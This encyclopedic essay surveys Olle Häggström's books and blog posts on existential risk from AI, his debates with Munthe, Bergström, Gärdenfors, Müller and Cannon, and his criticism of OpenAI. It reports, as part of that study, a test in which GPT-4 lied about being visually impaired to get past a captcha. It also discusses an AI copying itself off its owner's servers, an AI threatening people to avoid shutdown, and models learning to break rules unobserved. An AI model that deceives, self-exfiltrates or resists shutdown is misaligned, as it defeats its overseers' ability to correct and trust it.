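# Olle Häggström's writing and advocacy on AI risk in Sweden

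## Häggström's career and the book Here Be Dragons (2016)

Olle Häggström is a Swedish mathematician who has written about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) for more than a decade. He took his doctorate at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg in 1994, became professor of mathematical statistics at the University of Gothenburg in 2000, and returned to Chalmers as professor in 2002. Most of his research is in probability theory, much of it in percolation theory, the study of how connected paths form in random networks, as when water seeps through porous rock. He was elected to the mathematics class of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences in 2004, won the Rollo Davidson Prize for probabilists in 2005, and became a member of the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences in 2010.

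Since 2011 he has kept a blog, *Häggström hävdar* ("Häggström maintains"), where he has argued about religion, climate science, statistics and, increasingly, AI. His Chalmers University of Technology staff profile, *Olle Häggström*, describes him as a probabilist who has redirected much of his attention to futurology and the risks of AI. In the autumn of 2017 he helped run a two-month programme for visiting researchers in Gothenburg. *Guest Editorial* (Häggström and Rhodes, 2019) presents the programme as an attempt to turn the study of threats to humanity's survival into an academic discipline. That October he also sat on a European Parliament panel on AI with the psychologist Steven Pinker, and he turned his preparations into an essay (Häggström, 2017).

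An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a comparably permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across the whole range of relevant cognitive abilities, so even a very strong chess program does not qualify. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds humans across that range. *AI alignment* is the problem of making sure that powerful AI systems have goals compatible with human values and welfare. The fear connecting these terms is that someone will build a superintelligence before anyone has solved alignment.

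### The thesis of the book

Häggström brought his concerns together in *Here Be Dragons: Science, Technology and the Future of Humanity*, which Oxford University Press published at the start of 2016. He set out the book's main claim in *Let us not run blindfolded into the minefield of future technologies*, the first of a series of posts on the publisher's blog. He argues there that politicians, funding agencies and most researchers are wrong to take for granted that more science and technology is always better, and that this assumption is very dangerous. He accepts that science has made people richer and their lives better, and he admits to a romantic fondness for knowledge pursued for its own sake. But he thinks some advances may leave humanity worse off, or dead, and that nobody can tell which ones from the quality of the research alone. He therefore wants those who choose what to study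 to weigh the dangers along with the promise.

AI is one of many subjects in Häggström's *Here Be Dragons* (2016), which has ten chapters. The second covers the planet and its biosphere, the third the engineering of "better humans", the fourth computers and the fifth nanotechnology. Later chapters cover scientific method, statistical arguments about doomsday, asteroids and other catastrophes, and the search for life in space. Häggström treats the different technologies in a similar way. Spraying sulphur into the upper atmosphere could cool the Earth, for instance, but a later generation that had to stop spraying would face a sudden jump in temperature. In the computer chapter, he asks what a superintelligent machine would want. He later recalled building on papers by Steve Omohundro and Max Tegmark. The chapter also draws on an account of machine motives that he came to call the Omohundro–Bostrom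 theory.

Häggström considered halting progress altogether neither attractive nor realistic. In the blog post he proposed steering it with help from an international body, modelled on the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, that would summarise research on each technology's benefits and risks and recommend policy. At the end of the book he calls for far more funding for research on the future, a total ban on sending messages to possible alien civilisations, and investment in clean energy. He rejects a blanket ban on AI and asks researchers to shift their effort from making systems more capable to making them safe.

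### How to act on a vast danger of unknown probability

All of this advice rests on an assumption about how much people alive today should give up to reduce a danger when nobody knows how likely it is. Häggström leaves that question for the last chapter.

Economists usually start by discounting, which reduces the value of a future good or harm by a fixed percentage for each year until it occurs. At 5 per cent a year, a catastrophe a century away counts for about 0.6 per cent of the same catastrophe today. Häggström distrusts a method that gives future people almost no weight, but he does not reject it. In a review of the book, also titled *Here Be Dragons*, in the journal *Filosofisk tidskrift*, the philosopher Lars Bergström (2016) found him wavering, because without discounting the living might have to cut their own welfare to the minimum for the sake of their descendants.

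The philosopher Nick Bostrom goes to the other extreme and counts every possible future life. Häggström (2015) sets out the arithmetic in *Vår oförmåga att ta till oss stora dödssiffror*, a post on why people cannot feel large death tolls. If Earth holds a billion people at any one time for a billion years, and each lives a hundred years, the total comes to 10^16 lives. Settling space would raise it to 10^34. These totals are then multiplied by probabilities to give an expected value. Even with the smaller total, lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point saves, on average, a hundred million lives, and hardly any other use of money can compete.

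Häggström tests this reasoning on a hard case, which *Harbingers of Doom* (2016), a hostile review on the sceptics' website Debunking Denialism, retells. The president of the United States learns that there is a one-in-a-million chance that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is about to set off a doomsday weapon. The president can prevent it only by destroying Germany and killing everyone in it. Bostrom's lower figure puts the lives at stake at 10^16, so the risk equals an expected loss of ten billion lives. That exceeds Germany's population of some eighty million, so the calculation favours destroying the country. Häggström rejects this conclusion because he holds that some acts are impermissible whatever the calculation yields. He still uses expected value as an aid to thought, but not as the final criterion for a decision.

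That verdict rules out atrocity but leaves open how much money and effort to spend on a remote danger. On that question, Häggström had a critic in Christian Munthe, a philosopher at the University of Gothenburg. In February 2015, Munthe had asked on his blog why people who worry about existential risk do not all go to Mass. He was alluding to Pascal's Wager, Blaise Pascal's argument that it is rational to believe in God however uncertain God's existence, since the possible reward is eternal. Munthe reasoned that if a huge stake can outweigh a vague probability in one case, it can in the other. The two men discussed the issue in Stockholm that April at Institute for Futures Studies' *The Price of Precaution* (2015), a seminar where Munthe spoke and Häggström commented. Häggström then answered him in several pages of the book, as Munthe noted in Philosophical Comment's *New paper on precaution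 and existential risk online for free reading* (2016).

Munthe (2019), in *The Black Hole Challenge*, finds three replies in those pages and accepts none of them. Häggström first says that the wager supports no particular action, because countless possible gods make incompatible demands. Munthe replies that countless imaginable catastrophes likewise compete for the same money. Häggström also says that the evidence for hellfire is far worse than the evidence for the dangers he discusses. Munthe answers that this requires a threshold of credibility, and that nobody has justified one. Finally, Häggström says that he asks only for a reasonable amount of research. Munthe asks what in his reasoning justifies stopping there, since a danger of unlimited size seems to justify unlimited spending and swallows every other good cause as a black hole swallows matter. Munthe does not conclude that people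 should ignore such dangers. He sketches two ways of capping what he calls the price of precaution and thinks the more pragmatic one is slightly better.

Munthe is right that the book contains no rule for when to stop. But the second reply is stronger than he allows, at least for AI, because there Häggström was not relying on a tiny probability. In April 2015 he debated the computer scientist Thore Husfeldt, who had imagined a "Library of Turing" containing every possible computer program up to 10^20 characters long. Husfeldt granted that the library would contain a superintelligent program, but argued that such programs are so rare that a blind search would outlast geological time. Häggström agreed about blind search but denied that anyone needs to search blindly. Natural selection produced the human brain through small improvements, and programmers can also make deliberate leaps. He thought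 there was "a good chance (or risk!)" that superintelligence would arrive before 2100. Someone who believes that, and who also doubts that alignment will be solved in time, can justify a research budget without appealing to 10^16 future lives. The comparison with Pascal is a stronger objection to the more remote dangers in the book, such as an attack by aliens who have picked up our radio messages.

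### The reviews

Press reviews of the book were friendly. Häggström (2016) collected the early reviews in a blog post, *Reaktioner på Here Be Dragons*, and warned that the bloggers among the reviewers ranged from good friends to passing acquaintances. In *New Scientist*, Jonathon Keats called the book "an essential provocation", though he wondered whether humanity, by not sending messages into space, might miss advice that would have saved it. Stephen Cave, in the *Financial Times*, liked that Häggström makes no confident predictions.

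Bergström found the book well written and worth pondering, but criticized its philosophy. Häggström leans towards the view that a mind is a kind of computation, which would mean that a computer could feel joy and pain. One of his reasons is that if a good friend turned out to have a computer in his skull, Häggström would probably still regard him as conscious. Bergström suspects that he would instead conclude the friend had been a zombie all along, but adds that neither man's guess about his own reaction proves much.

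Bergström is less convincing on superintelligence. He argues that a robot only obeys its program, so the chess computer Deep Blue could find a new move but would never have come up with poisoning Garry Kasparov's coffee. But obeying a program can itself be dangerous. In the standard example, which Häggström takes from Bostrom, a machine with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible turns the planet, including humanity, into paperclips without disobeying anyone. Bergström also doubts that a machine could use threats to stop people from pulling its plug, since the threats are empty once the plug is out, but they would only need to work before then. He concedes that he cannot see how to rule out machines running amok. He also cited Häggström's own remark that most experts find an intelligence explosion (a runaway process in which machines build ever smarter machines) wholly unrealistic.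 Häggström replied on his blog in April 2016 that most of these experts had never seriously considered the question. This reply weakens the appeal to expert opinion but does not affect Bergström's other arguments.

Bergström's last question is harder to dismiss. He asks how Häggström knows that humanity's survival is desirable, given that Häggström does not believe in objective moral truths and that conscious machines might lead happier lives than the people they replaced. Bergström complains that the book has no argument on this point. Häggström seems to treat it as common ground. In a blog post of April 2015, he assumed that his readers shared his wish that humanity should not perish. Most of them surely do, but the assumption will not persuade anyone who would welcome machines replacing humanity.

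The economist Robin Hanson made narrower complaints in a blog post about the book, also titled *Here Be Dragons*. Hanson forecasts a society of brain emulations, which are software copies of human minds. Häggström had summarised this as a crowded world of copies working near subsistence level, many of whom exist for a few hours and then end. Häggström wrote that the theory requires hardware costs to keep falling exponentially, but Hanson says it requires only that an emulation at some point cost much less than a human worker. Hanson also writes that he never proposed to keep the copies content by stimulating their pleasure centres; he expects them to find meaning in demanding work and to spend their time in splendid virtual surroundings. Häggström had advised readers to take the scenario with a grain of salt "(or a full bushel)" because it applies economics far beyond the conditions in which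 anyone has tested it. Hanson objects that the same could be said of any theory about things not yet seen. In his list of reactions, Häggström called Hanson's displeasure partly justified but did not say which part.

By far the longest attack on the book was Debunking Denialism's ten-part review, which alleged factual errors in history, philosophy, statistics, chemistry, biology and astrophysics. The reviewer had already quarrelled with Häggström over statistical significance. According to Debunking Denialism's *New Nature Methods Paper Argues that P Values Should be Discarded* (2015), Häggström ended that exchange by calling the latest instalment a "self-parody".

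Two of the errors alleged in the opening part of Debunking Denialism's *Harbingers of Doom* (2016) do not undermine the book's arguments. The book's title alludes to a legend that medieval mapmakers wrote "here be dragons" across unknown regions. The critic correctly says that they did not, and quotes an earlier Oxford University Press book, also called *Here Be Dragons*, in support. The phrase survives on two globes from around 1500, one of which may be a cast of the other. No argument in Häggström's book depends on the dragons, which are a metaphor. Häggström also wrote that the Swedish Research Council, a state funder of basic research, judges applications by quality alone, and he called its neglect of humanity's future "negligence bordering on insanity". The critic correctly points out that the council had four criteria: scientific quality, originality, the applicant's merits and feasibility.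 Häggström's complaint still stands, because none of the four concerns how the results might affect the world.

The critic is more convincing when he argues from experience. He estimates that perhaps a million life scientists already know enough to make a biological weapon, and terrorists have had decades of published Soviet and American work to draw on, yet attacks have been very rare. Anyone who fears the spread of dangerous knowledge has to explain that record. The record is weaker evidence about technologies that do not exist yet, which are Häggström's main subject. In the closing part, the critic praises the chapters on climate and on the Doomsday Argument, a statistical attempt to predict humanity's end that Häggström argues against. Debunking Denialism's *Harbingers of Doom* ends by recommending the book.

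In *Announcing "Crunch Time for Humanity"*, the first post of an English-language blog he started in or after 2025, Häggström describes *Here Be Dragons* as treating AI as part of a "smorgasbord" of transformative technologies. At the time, he thought the decisive change was probably decades away, but he has since cut that estimate to years. He writes that parts of the book have aged reasonably well but that the chapter on AI is very much out of date, and he refers readers who want his present views to an essay from February 2025.

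## Tänkande maskiner (2021) and the argument that AI could take control

Häggström devoted one chapter of *Here Be Dragons* to AI. Five years later, in the spring of 2021, he published a whole book on the subject for general readers, *Tänkande maskiner* ("Thinking Machines"), in Swedish with Fri Tanke. Miroslaw Staron, a professor of software engineering, recommended it as popular science based on solid research in *Thinking machines*, a blog post of summer reading tips. In the first chapter, Häggström defines AGI as an AI that "has all the abilities that underlie human intelligence", each at the human level or above. The early chapters deal with biased algorithms and the future of work. Later ones cover when AGI might arrive, what goals it might have, machine consciousness and the people who deny that AI is dangerous.

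For the expanded edition of 2023, Häggström wrote an afterword of some seventy pages, *Händelseutvecklingen 2021–2023* ("The course of events 2021–2023"). He dated a new era to 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, although he thought the company's next model, GPT-4, was the bigger technical advance. The first edition had ignored reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. By 2023 companies relied on RLHF to make their chatbots polite and helpful, and he called the omission something of a misjudgement. He had expected machines to take manual jobs first, but now thought a plumber's job was safer than a lawyer's. He also withdrew his earlier view that any attempt to slow AI development was hopelessly unrealistic.

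### The argument in three claims

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) bases the argument that AI could take control on three claims. Claim 1a is that people can build a machine vastly superior to humans in the cognitive abilities that matter for taking over the world. Claim 1b is that they can do so in the not-too-distant future. Claim 2 is that such a machine may develop goals very different from human values and put them before human welfare, unless its makers align its goals with those values. If all three claims are true, building ever stronger AI without solving alignment could end in a conflict that humanity loses.

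Häggström argues that a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could do terrible harm even before robots improve, although people often object that it only produces text. AI systems already act on the internet through software tools, he notes, and they could get people to carry out physical tasks for them. In the afterword he recalls Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the language model LaMDA was conscious and suffering, and who put it in touch with a lawyer. Häggström considers the evidence for LaMDA's suffering close to nil, but reasons that if a weak model could mislead an AI engineer by accident, a strong one might manipulate people on purpose. He also worries about self-exfiltration, a term from OpenAI's Jan Leike for an AI that copies itself to a server outside its owner's control. Developers train a model before they test it, so a model capable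 of escaping could do so before the test.

### Whether machines can outthink people

Häggström supports claim 1a with two assumptions. The first is that evolution does not produce perfect designs, so human brains are probably far below the highest attainable intelligence. The second is that thinking is fundamentally information processing, which silicon can carry out as well as living cells can. The second is more controversial, and some critics deny that today's AI has any intelligence at all.

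In *AI är mänsklighetens största ödesfråga* ("AI is humanity's most fateful question"), a lecture in Lund, Häggström (2025) calls one of their errors *reductio ad reductem*, which is concluding that a whole does not exist because it breaks down into simple parts. His examples are the claims that language models only predict the next word and that their neural networks only multiply matrices. He points out that Albert Einstein was intelligent even though his brain consisted of atoms and elementary particles, each of them completely stupid.

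The comparison shows that something made of simple parts can be intelligent, but not that any particular machine is, since a pocket calculator also has simple parts. Häggström therefore needs evidence of what the machines can do, and his favourite example in the afterword is a riddle that researchers gave Google's language model PaLM in 2022. The riddle describes a man in a world-famous French museum who looks at its best-known painting and is reminded by the artist of a cartoon character from his childhood. It asks which country the object in the character's hand comes from. PaLM identified the museum as the Louvre, the painting as the *Mona Lisa* and the artist as Leonardo da Vinci. It then linked him to the Ninja Turtle named Leonardo, whose sword, a katana, comes from Japan. Häggström argues that anyone who would call this thinking in a person must call it thinking in PaLM.

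The comparison with Einstein's atoms also fails to answer the objection about next-word prediction, which concerns a model's task and not its parts. Häggström has a better answer to that objection: he argues that it confuses what a system's training rewarded with what the system does. Evolution "trained" humans to have as many fertile offspring as possible, yet people use contraception, and nobody dismisses a driving instructor's advice about seat belts as just an attempt to reproduce.

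In the afterword, Häggström goes through seven arguments against the intelligence of language models and asks whether each would also show that humans lack intelligence. This works well against the computer scientist Konstantine Arkoudas, who compiled fifty pages of GPT-4's blunders, including a wrong product for 1405 times 1421. Every human has said stupid things too, and a creature with GPT-4's talents could compile an equally embarrassing list about people. The approach works less well against the argument that a model trained on text has never encountered the things its words refer to. Häggström replies that people have no direct contact with a chair either, only with light and nerve signals. He grants that the two cases differ but sees no fundamental difference. However, a person can sit on the chair and discover a mistake, while a model that has only read about chairs depends on what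 others wrote.

Peter Gärdenfors, a cognitive scientist at Lund University, published the essay "Varför AI inte kommer att ta över världen" in the Swedish magazine *Sans* in 2024. In the English version, *Why AI won't take over the world* (Gärdenfors, 2024), he names Häggström among researchers he considers overconfident about AGI, though he finds Häggström's definition more precise than Bostrom's. He prefers the psychologist William Stern's definition of intelligence as a general ability to adapt one's thinking consciously to new demands. He argues that AI systems don't meet this definition because they cannot handle cases outside the domain of their training.

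Most of the essay presents *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, a book by the AI researcher Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith. They hold that human intelligence arises from a brain interacting with a body, other people and its surroundings, and that no mathematical model can capture anything so complex. They say that computers can model only *ergodic* systems, roughly those whose behaviour a long enough record will represent, and that most natural systems are not ergodic. Gärdenfors thinks they are probably right about nature but notes that they cannot prove it. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the computer scientist William Rapaport (2023) objects that they show at most that artificial general intelligence is impossible in practice with today's mathematics, not that it is logically impossible.

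A larger gap is that Claim 1a requires a machine that outperforms people, not one that copies their brains, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov without modelling his neurons. The objection that AI cannot cope with unfamiliar situations is more relevant, because an AI trying to seize power would keep meeting them. However, Gärdenfors illustrates it with the chatbots of the time, which he describes as limited to text and liable to lose track of a conversation. Those are faults of particular products, and later models are no longer limited to text.

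By the time the essay appeared, Häggström had also stopped treating AGI as the threshold that matters. In *Artificial General Intelligence and the Common Sense Argument*, Häggström (2022) had already criticised the assumption that AI must reach AGI before it can take control. In the afterword he gives two reasons for dropping the term. GPT-4 had blurred the border between narrow AI and AGI, because it was too broad for the first and too flawed for the second. And a definition that requires every human ability encourages people to relax whenever they find one that is missing. He recalls an automatic camera that was supposed to follow the ball in a football match but followed the linesman's bald head instead. He argues that the important threshold is when AI becomes good enough at a broad enough range of abilities to be better than humans at taking power. Among these abilities, he ranks language,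 manipulation and AI development highly. In the Lund lecture he said that an AI does not need to be able to tie a shoelace before it can take over the world, and admitted that he had helped overuse the term AGI.

This answers much of Gärdenfors's criticism, including his complaint in Lund University's *AI lacks common sense* that AI handles routine tasks better than people but struggles with new problems. Häggström did not name Gärdenfors in Lund, but he said that several people in the room believed AI had no real intelligence.

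### From decades to years

Häggström once thought claim 1b was a matter for later generations. In the first edition of *Tänkande maskiner* he wrote that AGI might take a century or more, or only a few decades. He added that it would be unwise to dismiss the views of OpenAI's employees, whose median guess in a 2020 poll was fifteen years. On his English-language blog, he writes that his timelines had been gradually shrinking since about 2019, and that getting to know Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, in early 2023 convinced him to take seriously timelines of years instead of decades. By September 2023 he thought the turning point might well come before 2030, though he still considered it quite possible that it would not come until the 2040s or later.

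He gives other reasons in the afterword. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, put the median date at 2050 for *transformative AI*, which she defines as AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Two years later she moved the date to 2040. Her colleague Tom Davidson had modelled how AI that helps with AI research could speed up its own improvement, especially since developers can run thousands or millions of copies at once. Häggström concedes that Cotra and Davidson work closely together and may share blind spots. The same caution applies to Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and in April 2025 published the scenario *AI 2027* with four colleagues. In it, AI matches the best human AI developers in 2027 and becomes superintelligent within months. In one of its two endings, humanity is extinct by 2030. Häggström calls it the best detailed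 forecast so far, but it is not independent evidence, since its lead author had already changed his mind.

Measurements give forecasts of AI progress a firmer basis. In March 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated how long a human expert would need for the tasks that AI can complete. The time had risen from a few seconds in 2019 to about an hour, doubling roughly every seven months. If that trend continued for three more years, the time would reach about 35 hours, nearly a full working week. In the Lund lecture Häggström acknowledges that such curve-fitting is very uncertain, but adds that progress seems, if anything, to have sped up since 2024.

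An AI that can complete longer tasks can't necessarily take power, but anyone who expects progress to level off has to explain why this trend would break. It is less clear whether AI will soon drive its own improvement. In the essay on the ethics of risking everything, Häggström treats it as uncertain whether an intelligence explosion would take off very quickly, and he leaves open when the best AI researchers will be machines.

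Claim 1b requires only that superhuman machines are not far off, not that there will be a runaway explosion. METR's measurements make the claim easier to defend now than when Häggström wrote the afterword, though he considers the timing much more open to reasonable debate than claim 1a.

### What a superintelligence would want

Claim 2 depends on the Omohundro–Bostrom theory of motives, which has two parts. Bostrom (2012) argued for both in *The Superintelligent Will*. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any final goal is compatible with arbitrarily high intelligence, so the paperclip machine could be brilliant and still have paperclips as its only goal. *Instrumental convergence* holds that capable agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means. The paperclip machine could make no paperclips if someone switched it off or cut its supply of metal, so it would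 try to stay running and gather resources, as would a machine whose only goal was to prove theorems. The theory is also named after Omohundro because of his earlier work on the same drives.

Häggström adds evidence from real systems, which sometimes behave badly despite their developers' efforts. In a test before GPT-4's release, the model needed to get past a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep robots off a website. It offered a person money for help, and when the person jokingly asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to be visually impaired. The lie served the task, much as the theory would predict, though the test was staged and nobody was harmed. Häggström also doubts that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) will cure such behaviour in much cleverer systems, because human raters cannot tell whether they are training a machine not to break the rules or to break them only where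 nobody notices.

In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019), Häggström examined four challenges to the theory. First, goals that refer to the machine itself can produce contradictions. For example, a machine whose final goal was to be stupid could hardly remain superintelligent. Second, as the physicist Tegmark had argued, a goal expressed in human concepts may lose its meaning once a machine understands the physical world better than its makers. Third, human motivation is messy, which casts doubt on the neat division between final goals and means. Häggström also discussed this problem on the podcast Philosophical Disquisitions, in *Häggström on AI Motivations and Risk* (2019). Fourth, there may be an objective morality. He judged none of these challenges conclusive and thought no other theory was available, but he called for humility about the theory's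 predictions.

### The Müller–Cannon objection

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), which Häggström had commented on in draft, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. They reconstruct it from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The first premise relies on *general* intelligence, the full range of human abilities and more, while the second relies on *instrumental* intelligence, skill at reaching whatever goals one has. Müller and Cannon argue that a machine with general intelligence could also reason about ethics, and would surely see that killing everyone for the sake of paperclips is a bad idea. They conclude that if "intelligence" has the same sense in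 both premises, at least one of them is false.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, but argues that it would have to judge any alternative by its current goal, the only standard it has. The paperclip machine would therefore switch to, say, protecting ecosystems only if that led to more paperclips, which it usually would not.

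Häggström allows that an AI might sometimes change its own goal. In his example, a more powerful AI that does care about ecosystems captures the paperclip machine and orders it to adopt the same goal. The captor threatens to smash the machine and destroy every paperclip in reach if it refuses, but promises that if it obeys, the captor will maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips the size of Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. The machine works out that obeying yields more paperclips, so it rewrites its own goal.

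Müller and Cannon give the example of a superintelligent machine that plays the board game Go. Believers in the theory, they say, readily suppose that the machine will think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", or even that it should kill all humans to improve its chances. They ask why it would never conclude that killing all humans is bad. Häggström answers that the machine can consider that thought, but that intelligence also means rejecting false statements, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. He argues that "bad" means "fewer wins" to a machine that cares only about Go, so "killing all humans is bad" is false in that sense if the killing leaves its wins unchanged.

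The reply defeats the charge of equivocation. A machine good enough at reaching its goals in the real world is dangerous whatever else it understands, and understanding ethics is different from caring about it. The philosopher Leonard Dung reaches the same conclusion in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* He adds that developers can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward they specify, including pointless ones. Some game-playing programs go in circles forever because doing so earns points.

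Häggström's reply is weaker as an account of the machines people will build, because it assumes a fixed final goal. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the paperclip machine could not rise above its narrow outlook, he answered that a machine that did so had never really had the paperclip goal. He later conceded that this was a bit circular, since the possibility of stable final goals is part of the theory he was defending. Dung also leaves open whether training on an arbitrary reward could produce the broad competence of a superintelligence. Claim 2 is less vulnerable to these doubts than the full theory, because it requires only that an unaligned machine *may* end up with goals that conflict with ours.

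### Could an objective morality save us?

If "bad" has a meaning that does not depend on anyone's goals, the Go-playing machine might discover it and stop. Häggström calls the conditions for this the *Moral Realism Tall Order*: objective moral truths must exist (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn them (his version of moral cognitivism), and knowing them must compel the agent to act on them (moral internalism). If any condition fails, the machine can reply that it understands the moral point but still prefers to win at Go.

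Even if the whole chain held, human survival would not be guaranteed, because the true morality might not favour it. Häggström uses Bostrom's example that if the objective truth is that pleasure should be maximised, a superintelligence ought to convert all matter into whatever arrangement feels the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are far from the best arrangement. He also describes an intermediate possibility, suggested by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, that a machine that keeps revising its goals might always settle on one of a limited number of end points. Alignment would then mean starting the machine close enough to a good end point.

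Dung thinks Häggström concedes too much to the optimists. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65 per cent of the specialists in metaethics leaned towards moral realism and 41 per cent towards internalism, so both views have serious support. But Dung reads internalism as a thesis about what counts as a moral judgement. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone, an internalist will conclude that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong. Internalism therefore gives little assurance that a machine won't kill. Häggström defined his third condition more strongly, as real compulsion, so his chain of conditions would still protect us if it held. Dung's point makes that much less likely, which strengthens the case for worrying.

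Häggström was sceptical about the Tall Order but gave it some probability. Since that lowers the risk without removing it, he concluded that the argument for existential risk still stands. This conclusion is weak on its own, because almost any danger has a probability above zero. He recognised this and added that he did not mean a tiny probability. In 2021 he put the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe within a hundred years at around 10 per cent. That figure is a personal judgement drawn from the whole of *Tänkande maskiner*. It cannot be derived from orthogonality or instrumental convergence, since they describe what a misaligned machine would do and not how often developers will build one.

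## The criticism of OpenAI and its rivals, and the call for a halt

Since 2023 Häggström has criticised AI developers by name. In an August 2025 blog post, Häggström (2025) called the conduct of the leading AI companies "a unilateral moral trespass against humanity", arguing that they were risking everyone's lives without asking permission. He now wants governments to stop them, although in 2021 he advised readers to drop the idea of a halt.

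### The case against Sam Altman

Häggström's main target is Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In February 2023 Altman published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which described how the company meant to handle the dangers of its work. Häggström's first reaction was almost identical to that of the blogger Scott Alexander, who imagined an oil company that would keep pumping oil but promised to do everything environmentalists ask once climate change became a real threat.

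That May, Häggström wrote an article for the Swedish magazine *Kvartal* under a headline saying that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, speaks with a forked tongue. Two weeks earlier, in grave, clearly prepared testimony, Altman had told a US Senate hearing that OpenAI was managing the risks responsibly. Häggström contrasted this with Altman's remark at a 2015 panel discussion that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that there would be some great companies in the meantime. He thought the old joke described OpenAI's business at least as well as the testimony did. The company kept trying and failing to stop its models from producing racist remarks or instructions for crimes, and released them anyway. The example bears on whether OpenAI keeps to its own standards when it has a product to sell, though racist remarks are far less serious than extinction.

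In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI now knew how to build AGI and was turning its attention to superintelligence. Häggström thought it reckless to assume that the forecast was wrong, though he did not claim that it was right. He warned that the US government might soon lose its chance to intervene.

Häggström was angrier in his post of 1 August 2025, a review of Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist*. He observed that Altman had talked fairly openly about extinction until OpenAI's board briefly ousted him in November 2023, and had then gone quiet. Häggström asked whether Altman had found evidence that the danger was smaller, or had merely realised that such talk was bad for business. In July Altman had tweeted that a new model was very good and that he was "not sure how i feel about it". Häggström told him, with swear words, to stop treating the public as his therapist and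 not to build the machine.

### The taxi at the bridge

A few days later, in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström made the moral case without relying on what Altman privately believes, which nobody outside OpenAI can determine. He asks the reader to imagine sitting in a taxi with two close relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap to save five minutes, with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car, an offer any sane passenger would refuse.

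Häggström then puts Altman, who was about to release GPT-5, in the driver's place. He points out three differences between the two situations. Nobody has a reliable probability for the AI case. The stakes are also far larger, since GPT-5 might help many millions of people and a rogue AI might kill eight billion. Finally, the taxi driver, unlike Altman, asks his passengers first. Häggström thinks all three differences strengthen Altman's duty to hold back, but only the last clearly does. An unknown probability could be far below 1 per cent, and a larger benefit is a reason to take the risk, even if the possible loss is larger still.

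Häggström compares OpenAI's release of GPT-4 to the Manhattan Project, where some physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the question and judged this very unlikely, but their 1946 report ended by calling further work "highly desirable". The project had gone ahead with the Trinity test in July 1945. OpenAI likewise released GPT-4, although its technical report concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and that the risks needed more research. Because the physicists' report was written after the test, the parallel depends on the doubts they had in 1945, not on the report's call for further work.

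Häggström wants the public to consent to AI development collectively, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He asks for collective consent because almost no large engineering project would go ahead if everyone affected could veto it, the way patients can refuse a treatment. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson holds that anything less than an individual veto should not be called informed consent. Häggström would want collective consent even if the technology were safe, because the companies expect it to transform work and the rest of society. He does not explain how people outside the United States, who have no vote there, would give their consent.

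### How much risk is acceptable

Häggström does not demand zero risk. He writes that even crossing a street has some chance of setting off a global catastrophe, much as wrong turns in Sarajevo in 1914 led to a world war. He would not object to the release of GPT-5 if it had a 10^-30 chance of ending civilisation.

He then considers a chance of one in a million. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 8 × 10^9 × 10^-6 = 8,000, a great many for a single product. He takes that figure seriously but does not rest his case on it, because it comes from multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss, the same step that makes Pascal's Wager suspect. Including the future lives that Bostrom counts would make the toll far larger. Häggström still sees merit in including them, but he now thinks this is an impractical detour when AI might kill everyone alive today by 2030.

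The computer scientist Scott Aaronson treats the limit as a matter of individual judgement and calls it the *Faust parameter*, the highest probability of AI-caused extinction that a person would accept in return for AI's benefits. His own is 2 per cent, because humanity faces many other threats and AI might save it from them. Häggström gives no figure for his own, but says it is far above 10^-30 and far below the current risk, which he puts well into double-digit percentages.

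He also warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carries a 2 per cent risk of human extinction, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98^*n*, which falls below one half after 35 releases. With several companies releasing models, 35 releases would not take long.

This calculation assumes that the risks are independent, which they probably are not. If alignment is easy, it is likely to be easy for many models at once, and a run of harmless releases is some evidence of that. In the extreme case, where one shared factor decides the outcome for every model, the total risk stays at 2 per cent. But newer models are stronger, so the risk per release could rise. The calculation does not apply to Aaronson's own 2 per cent, which covers AI development as a whole. Divided evenly among 35 independent releases, that figure would mean a risk of about one in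 1,700 for each.

Häggström does not derive his double-digit estimate and grants that others may contest it. He replies that developers should have to show convincingly, before release, that the risk is small. Makers of medicines and aircraft already work under a similar rule. This burden of proof lets him object to a release without proving his own estimate. However, a regulator would have to decide what counts as small, and he has declined to set a threshold.

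### Why he distrusts the safety tests

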